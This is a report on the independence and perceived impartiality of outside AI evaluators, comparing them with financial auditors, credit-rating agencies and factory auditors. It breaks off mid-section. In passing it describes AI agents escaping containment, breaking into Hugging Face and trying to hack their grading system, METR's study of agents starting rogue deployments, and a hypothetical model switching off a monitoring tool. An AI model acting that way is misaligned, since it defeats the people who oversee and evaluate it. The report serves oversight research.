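# Independence and Perceived Impartiality of Third-Party AI Auditors and Evaluators

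## Who checks AI companies from outside, and what does independence mean?

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or examine its safety practices. Some give a model questions or tasks and record what it can do, such as finding a flaw in software. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. A few examine the company's safety procedures and whether staff follow them. Much of the recent argument about this work concerns two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

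Terms in this field are not yet used consistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination that assures others that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. An auditor is therefore an evaluator that checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and issues a finding. For example, a group that measures how well a model writes malicious code is an evaluator, and it acts as an auditor if it also judges whether the company kept its promise to withhold models above a certain skill level.

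### The kinds of evaluator

The most prominent evaluators are non-profits, and the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in California. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research group led by a former OpenAI researcher, and became a separate organisation in 2023, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR is known for measuring the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can finish on its own. It relies on donations. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

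Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a commercial evaluator. It will test Claude models and their safeguards under a deal announced in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this kind of work over five years.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit that testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. UK AISI has no regulatory powers.

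Academics also do some of the work. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that universities, government agencies and civil society groups can act as evaluators without being evaluation organisations. Outside evaluators often have limited access. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

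The newest kind is the independent verification organisation, or IVO, a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed the idea in June 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". California passed a law in September 2026 that sets standards for IVOs.

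An evaluator of any kind may also be *embedded*, meaning its people work inside the AI company with some of the access staff have. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long divided independence into two parts, and the division also works well for AI evaluators. An evaluator is independent *in fact* if its ties to the company, to a government or to a cause do not sway its judgement. It is independent *in appearance*, also called perceived impartiality, if an informed outsider would see no reason to think that they do. Because the outsider must be informed, an evaluator does not qualify just because its conflicts are unknown.

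METR shows how an evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR has itself disclosed that it gets access to companies' products without paying for all the computing power it uses, which it says gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of the people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. An informed outsider could reasonably question METR's impartiality because of these ties, but they don't show that any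 METR report was softer than it should have been. If its researchers would have written the same reports without these ties, METR is independent in fact but falls short in appearance.

Even if METR cut every one of those ties, it could still tone down a report in order to be invited back for the next model, and no disclosure form would reveal it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The remark is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, so it is evidence of a worry, not of any particular softened report.

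Nobody can inspect an evaluator's judgement directly, so nearly all proposed tests of independence examine its ties to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that sets a different minimum. It says frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

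The two lists can give different results for the same evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude as part of a joint business to sell AI to large companies. That looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter would rule out, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation deal did not address the potential conflict. It is less clear whether Accenture fails Anthropic's own test, because a firm of its size can have a large contract with Anthropic without depending on it. METR would easily pass the letter's test, but an evaluator that works on the company's hardware and in its offices does depend on the company operationally, at least in the plain sense of the word, and embedding makes some of that dependence unavoidable.

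### From measuring to punishing

Evaluators also differ in how much coercive force a bad result has on the company, from none to a great deal.

An evaluator has the least influence when it only *measures*. For example, METR measures the length of tasks an agent can finish, and a company may ignore its figures. An evaluator that *advises* also tells the company what to fix. Goodfire, a research company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI debug its training runs, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

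*Publishing* lets customers, investors, journalists and legislators put pressure on a company over a bad report, even though the evaluator has no power over it. The amount of pressure depends on editorial control, the right to decide what a report says and whether it is published. Reuters reported that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biological weapons, is in the lowest for now.

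The next step is *reporting to a regulator*. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulatory bodies, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. An evaluator has an *enforcement role* if it has the power to punish, block or license, or a duty to pass its findings to a body with that power.

An evaluator that *certifies* decides whether a company has met a standard. Fathom intends IVOs to do this job. Being refused a certificate harms a company to the extent that customers, insurers or the law demand one. The strongest powers are to *block or punish*, which means stopping a release, imposing a fine or withdrawing a licence. METR, Faculty and UK AISI have none of these powers. The usual precedent for embedded evaluators can obscure this, because it comes from banking, where government supervisors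 sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes this comparison. It fits where the evaluators work better than what they can do, since bank supervisors answer to agencies that can fine a bank or restrict its business.

### Misuse policing

All the roles in that range involve checking the company. Misuse policing is separate because it involves finding or reporting individuals who misuse AI systems. Testing whether a model *could* help someone make a pathogen is ordinary evaluation, but identifying a customer who is trying to make one is misuse policing.

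Such work might mean screening customers before they get a model with fewer safeguards, or reviewing usage logs for signs of fraud or weapons research. It might also mean watching the company's own staff, for instance to catch an engineer who uses an unreleased model with strong hacking skills to attack a private target. How coercive this work is depends on who receives the report, since the company's security team may close an account but the police may start a prosecution.

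Evaluators' current terms exclude much of this. Reuters reports that METR cannot access customer data at Anthropic, so it cannot search users' conversations. It is less clear whether misuse by staff is excluded. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to speak directly to employees and to report incidents, and an engineer who knows that "incidents" might include a colleague's conduct may talk less freely about how training is going. That would be a *role conflict*, a situation in which doing one of an evaluator's jobs well makes another harder to do or less credible.

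### Two kinds of trust

An evaluator needs companies to give it access and the public to believe its reports. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements about itself draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

An evaluator needs *candour* from the company, meaning a willingness to show damaging information that the company could have withheld. A contract can guarantee documents and log-ins, but it is much less able to guarantee that an engineer will mention a test result that was never written down. Interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

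The importance of public trust in an evaluator depends on why the company brought the evaluator in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, lists three uses for outside evaluators: confirming the company's own results, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff. A virologist who helps a company design a better test is useful even if no one outside the company hears about it. But if the company wants outsiders to accept its claim that a model is safe, it gains very little from an evaluator they don't believe.

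Terms that help with one kind of trust can damage the other. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. One can see why a company with that control would be readier to open its files. It is also just what critics seize on. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the assessing teams and choose which staff they spoke to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article disclosed.)

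Neither a company's trust in an evaluator nor the public's trust proves that the evaluator is impartial. A company may be candid with an evaluator because it expects a lenient report, and the public may trust a well-known evaluator that hasn't earned that trust.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until the late summer of 2026, few people outside the field paid much attention to evaluators. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a third researcher to investigate. The investigators had six days on site in all, and so much material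 that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar incidents, which Amodei describes as less severe.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators a public cause with an essay calling for slower AI development. In it he committed Anthropic to giving a third-party team ongoing, employee-like access, so that outsiders could verify whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a great idea" the same day and promised to do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture six days later and had given METR access by mid-October. OpenAI named four assessors in November, on terms that several researchers thought fell well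 short of Altman's promise. It had already dismissed three employees, two of whom believe the reason was their contact with evaluators.

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the Accenture deal but before METR's arrival at Anthropic. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the wording, which commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work as intended, and a board committee that receives all their reports.

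The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. It leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Under its text, the commitments might one day become law. By November, Amodei was asking for that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

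## What makes an evaluator lean toward the company it examines?

The White House accord sets up no common auditor, so for now each company picks its own evaluator. An evaluator chosen this way has reasons to go easy on the company even before it has any power to punish. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list payment, dependence on repeat contracts from one company, shares in that company and the hope of a later job there. An evaluator may also need the company's permission to see its models, belong to a firm that does other business with it, or have friends on its staff.

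### How each tie can change a judgement

The size of an evaluator's fee probably matters less than who decides whether to hire it again. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They describe an auditor selected by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection", while one appointed by a public body offers "quality for re-selection". Both want more work, so each tries to please whoever hires it. These labels are an idealised summary of earlier research, and Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any auditor performed.

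Evaluators often promise that their pay will never depend on their findings. That protects the fee for the current report, but the company can still give the next contract to somebody else without explanation. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers and generally charges market rates, makes this promise in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio, which asks some companies to cover its costs, has the same rule.

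An evaluator that takes no money from a company has much the same problem if it needs access to the company's models. Companies open their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side", an interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The interviewee blamed short testing windows and limited access on this. The pressure can make an evaluator less willing to push for an extra week of testing or to keep a paragraph that the company wants removed, even if it never changes the wording of a conclusion.

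An evaluator has more to lose from a harsh finding when it also sells the company other services. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron's collapse in 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so offending the client would have put more than the audit fee at risk. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting the client. In a large firm, some of this pressure can come from the auditor's own colleagues, who want to keep selling the client other services.

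An evaluator who owns shares in a company has a stake in the finding, because a bad report can lower the shares' value. Some of the people who know how to test frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and may still hold shares from those jobs. Koivula and Tlaie note that these people usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. To avoid this conflict, Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

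Having worked at an AI company, or hoping to, can bias an evaluator in its favor. An evaluator who wants a job there has a reason not to antagonize it, and one who recently left may accept as normal a practice that an outsider would question.

Friendship matters most when a result is ambiguous. If a model behaves strangely in a test and a company researcher offers an innocent explanation, an evaluator who has known that researcher for years will probably accept it more readily than a stranger would. But a company engineer may also tell a friend about a failed test that nobody wrote down. Friendship can therefore make the company more candid and the evaluator less impartial, and it will make the public more suspicious if it comes out.

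### How honest auditors drift

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argue that professionals can lose their impartiality without being aware of it, a process they call moral seduction. They consider this a bigger problem than auditors signing findings they know are wrong, which is what rules against conflicts of interest mostly target.

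The bias starts when an auditor would like the client's accounts to be sound, and so takes favourable explanations at face value but looks for flaws in unfavourable ones. Accounting leaves room for this because many entries are estimates, such as how much of a debt a customer will repay. If the auditor accepts a generous estimate one year, a slightly more generous one the next year looks like a small change, and rejecting it would mean admitting an earlier mistake. Because the auditor never decides to lie, the threat of punishment for lying has little effect.

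In 2002, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported evidence in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that imagining a company as a client can bias an auditor's judgment. They gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different firm that did business with it. The auditors who imagined being hired by the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts complied with the rules, even though the client was imaginary and paid them nothing. The experiment did not measure how large the bias is in real audits, where fees encourage it but lawsuits and concern for reputation discourage it.

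AI evaluators have more room than accountants to lean toward the companies they examine. There is no accepted rule for deciding whether a model's odd answer is deception or a fault in the test, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern which information goes into their reports. An embedded evaluator will also make many of these judgments while working beside the people who trained the model. If Moore and his co-authors are right, an evaluator's sincere belief in its own impartiality is weak evidence of independence in fact.

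### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known failure of outside evaluators comes from bond ratings. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the safest grade. They once sold their ratings to investors, but from the 1970s they charged the bond issuers instead. Under this arrangement, known as *issuer-pays*, the organisation being rated chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

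Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to match. The comparison is unusually clean because both agencies rated the same borrowers at the same time, but it covers only corporate bonds and two agencies.

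The stakes were much higher by the 2000s, when banks bundled home loans into securities and needed AAA ratings to sell them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that disliked an agency's view took its business to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give in would have lost its share of a booming market at once, while the penalty for giving in was years away and never large enough to threaten the firm. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

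That figure alone does not prove bias, because an agency with no conflict of interest could also have failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. John Griffin and Dragon Tang came closer to separating bias from poor forecasting in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), a study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are pools of debt cut into slices of different risk. A leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported, and the deals that got the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Poor forecasting can explain a bad model, but it less convincingly explains departures from the model that mostly favoured the issuer.

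People who worry about AI auditing often cite this case. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the same structural mistake. Scholl makes this argument about IVOs, which would compete for AI companies' business under a government licence, much as the agencies operated with government approval. Scholl also doubts that customers will demand strict auditors. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because they would lose the building in a fire, but the buyer of an AI service may bear only a small part of the harm it could do and might prefer a verifier that doesn't slow down new features.

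The comparison fits IVOs better than it fits today's evaluators. A bond issuer needed a grade and could shop around until it got one, but an AI company can release a model without anyone's certificate, and METR's reports don't include a grade. Companies can still choose evaluators who are easier to deal with, or limit what evaluators see. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

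### Who pays for a factory audit, and who carries it out

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid overtime. The brand pays for some audits and the factory pays for others, so researchers can study the effect of who pays across many sites. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill did this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), using nearly 17,000 audits.

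Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the same factory before, which is the effect of familiarity that Moore et al. would predict. Less experienced teams, less trained teams and all-male teams also reported fewer violations, for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

The study counts only the violations that auditors recorded, because there is no complete list of actual violations. The researchers also did not randomly assign which factories paid for their own audits, so those factories may have differed from the others in ways the data missed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which randomly assigned pollution auditors, also supports the suspicion that who pays affects audits. Together with the bond ratings, these results make it hard to argue that professional pride cancels out the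 effect of who pays.

For AI, the finding about repeat visits is the more worrying one. Pooled funding, in which companies pay into a shared fund that hires the evaluators, could weaken the link between payment and judgement. But it wouldn't reduce familiarity, and embedding is designed to make evaluators familiar with the company. Embedded evaluators also learn things that visitors would miss, so the factory result doesn't show whether the benefits of embedding outweigh the risk of bias. It does suggest watching for a decline in the number of problems that the same team reports over time.

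### METR's account of its own concessions

Direct evidence about AI evaluators is much scarcer, and some of the most useful comes from METR. According to METR's account of its funding, it refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies. But the free computing it gets from those companies still gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows what that incentive did in practice. In a trial, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not have made it very hard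 to shut down.

METR says in a footnote that its need for strong working relationships affected the design of the trial and smaller decisions. It let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its private information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes dropped criticisms of a company when it could not firmly defend them and they mattered little to its main conclusions.

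METR lists leaving out weak, marginal claims among the effects of its relationships with the companies, which implies that it would otherwise have printed some of them. A careful evaluator with no ties might also have left them out. But if METR did not hold flattering claims to the same standard, the report leans toward the companies in its details, and this is the clearest sign in any of these AI cases of a tie changing what an evaluator published. It does not show that the main conclusion is wrong. METR stands by that conclusion, which did not favour the four companies, and the companies had no right to block publication.

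The footnote also makes METR look more compromised than an evaluator that made the same concessions without disclosing them. Readers who trust METR less for disclosing its concessions would give evaluators a reason to hide theirs, so it is fairer to compare METR's concessions with those other evaluators have likely made in private.

### SecureBio's four days with Astra

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit but then received only four, according to the disclosure that NPR found. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio's access to the earlier GPT-5.5 was also short, from 2 to 9 April. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators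 often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

SecureBio's headline results were not ones that an evaluator eager to please OpenAI would have chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. The model also produced the first answer to earn full marks from SecureBio on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, though expert reviewers were unsure that the method would work in practice.

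The case shows how a company can influence a finding without influencing the evaluator, and it gives no sign that SecureBio's judgement was biased. Four days of testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are poor evidence that it lacks one, because a longer test might have found it. Errors from a short test therefore tend to favour the company. OpenAI's section on SecureBio's work leaves out the length of the test, so a reader who saw only that section would have no reason to discount the results.

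SecureBio also faced a pressure that is hard to see from outside, which is that if it had refused to test Astra on those terms, the public would have had no SecureBio results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" and that what evaluators accept depends on "how much dignity they have". SecureBio accepted the terms and disclosed them. The disclosure keeps its report honest, but accepting the terms lets OpenAI cite an outside evaluation that was much shorter than the standard recommends.

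### Evaluators with something else to sell

Accenture has a conflict of interest because Anthropic set up a joint business with it to sell Claude to large companies (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty, the part of Accenture that tests Claude, reported that Claude deceives its users, Accenture's sales staff would have to explain that report to prospective clients.

Anthropic presents the same experience as an advantage, since Accenture knows how businesses use AI and can bring that knowledge to its tests. That argument is reasonable for some tests but weaker for judging whether Anthropic has kept its own safety promises, which is also part of an embedded evaluator's job. Anthropic has conceded part of the problem with payment, saying that in the long run the money "should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times reported, but pooled money would not affect the joint sales business.

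The suspicion rests on the structure of the deal, not on evidence that Faculty has softened a finding. NPR, which raised the conflict, reported no such case. The comparison with Andersen is also limited, because Andersen's consulting fees from Enron are on record, while Anthropic and Accenture have not said how much of Accenture's income depends on Claude.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has a different conflict of interest because it will use its own commercial platform for the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire also now knows how much OpenAI's good opinion could be worth.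 Because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, the public mistaking technical help for an independent check is a greater risk here than a biased public report.

Selling tools can also push an evaluator to be harsher. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which develops automated tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, to test Astra's resistance to hidden malicious instructions. A firm like that has reason to keep a large AI company happy, but also to find flaws, because flaws make its tools look necessary. Outsiders can't tell from the business model alone which motive is stronger.

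### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved under 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. Several mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about the funding.

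Epoch added in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and solutions to all but 50 held back for checking. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

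In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own score. The gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Publishing the result counts slightly in Epoch's favour, since it embarrassed OpenAI, which was Epoch's funder.

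Epoch did not produce a biased finding in this dispute, since OpenAI had run the disputed test itself. But the dispute made Epoch look less independent, and much of that damage came from secrecy about the funding. Mathematicians who learn about a funder only afterwards couldn't consider it when deciding whether to take part, and they have reason to wonder what else they haven't been told.

### Why expertise and ties come together

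Barring everyone with ties to AI companies would leave very few evaluators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that evaluators must have expertise, and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with the people they assess. METR says it weighs "required skills and potential bias" under its conflict-of-interest policy.

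The factory audits give this reply some support. Poorly trained teams reported fewer violations, so replacing skilled evaluators who have ties to the company with unskilled, independent ones could produce more lenient reports. Unskilled evaluators are also easier to mislead, because they don't know which documents to ask for.

Some ties to AI companies are much harder for evaluators to avoid than others. Nobody can learn how frontier models are trained without spending time around the people who train them, so past jobs and friendships are nearly unavoidable for now. Former employees can sell their shares without losing any skill, and those who can't sell yet can work on another company's models in the meantime. A joint sales business adds little to an evaluator's skill beyond some knowledge of customers, which Accenture could get from clients who use other companies' models. Free computing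 falls somewhere in between. METR needs a great deal of it to test expensive models, but a funder with no stake in the result could provide it.

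## Why might the power to punish cost an evaluator trust, and why might it add to it?

Contracts, free computing and access to models give a company influence over its evaluator. An enforcement role would give the evaluator some control over the company. This could make the evaluator harder to ignore, but it would also give the company a reason to hide damaging information.

### Why a company might stop volunteering information

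Some of the most useful information an evaluator receives is information it didn't know to ask for. Suppose an engineer finds a log, an automatic record of what a model did, showing that the model switched off a monitoring tool during a test. If the evaluator can only advise, the company can share the log and get expert help with a fault it probably wants to fix anyway. If the evaluator can fine the company or delay a launch, the log is also evidence against the company. The company's lawyers will want to review it before the evaluator does, and staff may write less down in future. The loss of records does more lasting harm, because an evaluator can't obtain records that don't exist.

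An example with invented numbers shows how the threat works. Let V be what the company gains by sharing the log, q the chance that sharing it leads to a penalty, and L the size of the penalty. A company that weighs only these things shares the log if V is greater than the expected penalty, qL. Suppose V = 10 and L = 100. If q is 0.05, the expected penalty is 5 and the company shares the log. If q is 0.2, the expected penalty is 20 and the company withholds the log, even though the size of the penalty and the evaluator's skill and fairness are unchanged.

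A duty to disclose can reverse that decision. Suppose the law fines a company 50 for withholding such a log, and the evaluator discovers 30% of withheld logs. Withholding now costs the company an expected 15. Sharing costs it a net 10, the expected penalty of 20 minus the benefit of 10, so the company shares again. Compelled disclosure can therefore replace some of the voluntary disclosure that enforcement discourages.

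Fining a company for withholding information works much better for logs than for unrecorded suspicions. A fine of 50 is enough only if the evaluator has a better than 20% chance of discovering what the company withheld. If an engineer never writes down a suspicion, that chance might be 2%, and the fine would have to exceed 500 to have the same effect. Another option is to lower q for people who come forward, as aviation's confidential reporting schemes do.

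### Why an evaluator without power may be ignored or captured

The example assumes that the company wants help with the fault. If it cares more about its launch date, V is small, and it may not share the log even with an evaluator who has no power to punish. If that evaluator writes a damning report, the company can still release the model on schedule.

Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too dangerous to release. Their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, and the possibility of failure can become "unthinkable or at least unspeakable". Brundage and colleagues see outside auditors as a counterweight to this pressure.

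An auditor has more influence if the company loses something by ignoring it. A safety team that wants to delay a launch could then point to the penalty for an adverse finding. The power to punish might even make some employees more candid, because someone worried about a launch has little reason to risk their career by talking to an evaluator who can't affect it. The claim that enforcement destroys candour assumes that everyone in the company has the same interest, which is clearly wrong when a safety team and a product team are in dispute.

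An evaluator with a legal right of entry doesn't need to soften its reports to be invited back, which can help it stay impartial. But a company also gains more by influencing an evaluator that can stop a launch, so it may spend more on trying to capture it through lobbying, lawsuits and attractive job offers. The evaluator may also become more hesitant, because halting a product worth billions takes more confidence than criticising it in a report. An evaluator who is 70% sure of a fault might publish the criticism but not order the halt.

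### What a clean report is worth to its reader

Whether an evaluator is too lenient or the company hides information, the public may see only a report that lists no serious problems. A second invented example shows how much such a report should reassure a reader.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 30 have a serious problem. An evaluator finds 80% of these problems, reports every one it finds and never raises a false alarm. It reports problems in 24 systems and gives clean reports to the other 76, which are the 70 sound systems and the 6 whose problems it missed. A system with a clean report has a 6 in 76 chance, or about 8%, of having a serious problem. The other rows below use the same calculation.

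| Serious problems found | Share of those reported | Chance that a clean report hides one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | About 8% |
| 80% | Half | About 20% |
| 50% | All | About 18% |
| 50% | Half | About 24% |

The second row could describe an evaluator that stays quiet to protect its access, and the third an evaluator that reports everything but learns less because companies hide more. With these numbers, giving a timid evaluator enough power to speak freely would barely help readers if companies hid that much in response. But if compelled disclosure kept the share of problems found at 65%, the chance would fall from 20% to about 13%.

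People who read an evaluator's reports don't see these percentages. If they mistake the evaluator in the second row for the one in the first, they will trust its clean reports far too much, so high public trust would be a bad sign in that case.

### The slippery slope framework

Whether power lowers trust depends partly on how people react to authority, which tax researchers have studied in a long series of experiments. Many of these test the *slippery slope* framework from *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008). The framework defines power as taxpayers' belief that the authorities can detect and punish evasion, and trust as their belief that the authorities mean well and work for the common good. Either one can make people pay. Power produces *enforced* compliance, from fear of punishment, and trust produces *voluntary* compliance, from a sense of obligation.

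Kirchler and colleagues expect trust to matter most when power is low, and power to matter most when trust is low. They also expect trust and power to change each other, in a direction that depends on whether people see the power as coercive or legitimate. *Coercive* power pushes people to act against their will, while *legitimate* power belongs to an authority that people accept and defer to voluntarily. An honest taxpayer may trust the authority less after taking more frequent audits as a sign of suspicion, or trust it more because they are glad to see cheats punished. The "slippery slope" in the framework's name refers to a downward spiral in which taxpayers see a distrusted authority's routine audit as hostile and hide more, and the authority then audits harder.

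Voluntary compliance is the closest thing to candour in this framework. A company that withholds a log is like a taxpayer who cheats on items that auditors are unlikely to check.

### What the tax experiments found

Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler (2010) ran the first tests in *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance*. They asked 120 students to imagine living in an invented country and to decide, in each of 20 rounds, how much of a 1,400-unit tax bill to pay. The students read that the country's authorities were either trustworthy or not, and either powerful or weak. The actual chance of an audit was 10% for everyone. When the authorities were described as untrustworthy and weak, students paid 656 units on average. Trust alone raised the average to 719 and power alone to 796, but neither increase was statistically reliable. Trust and power together raised it to 1,043.

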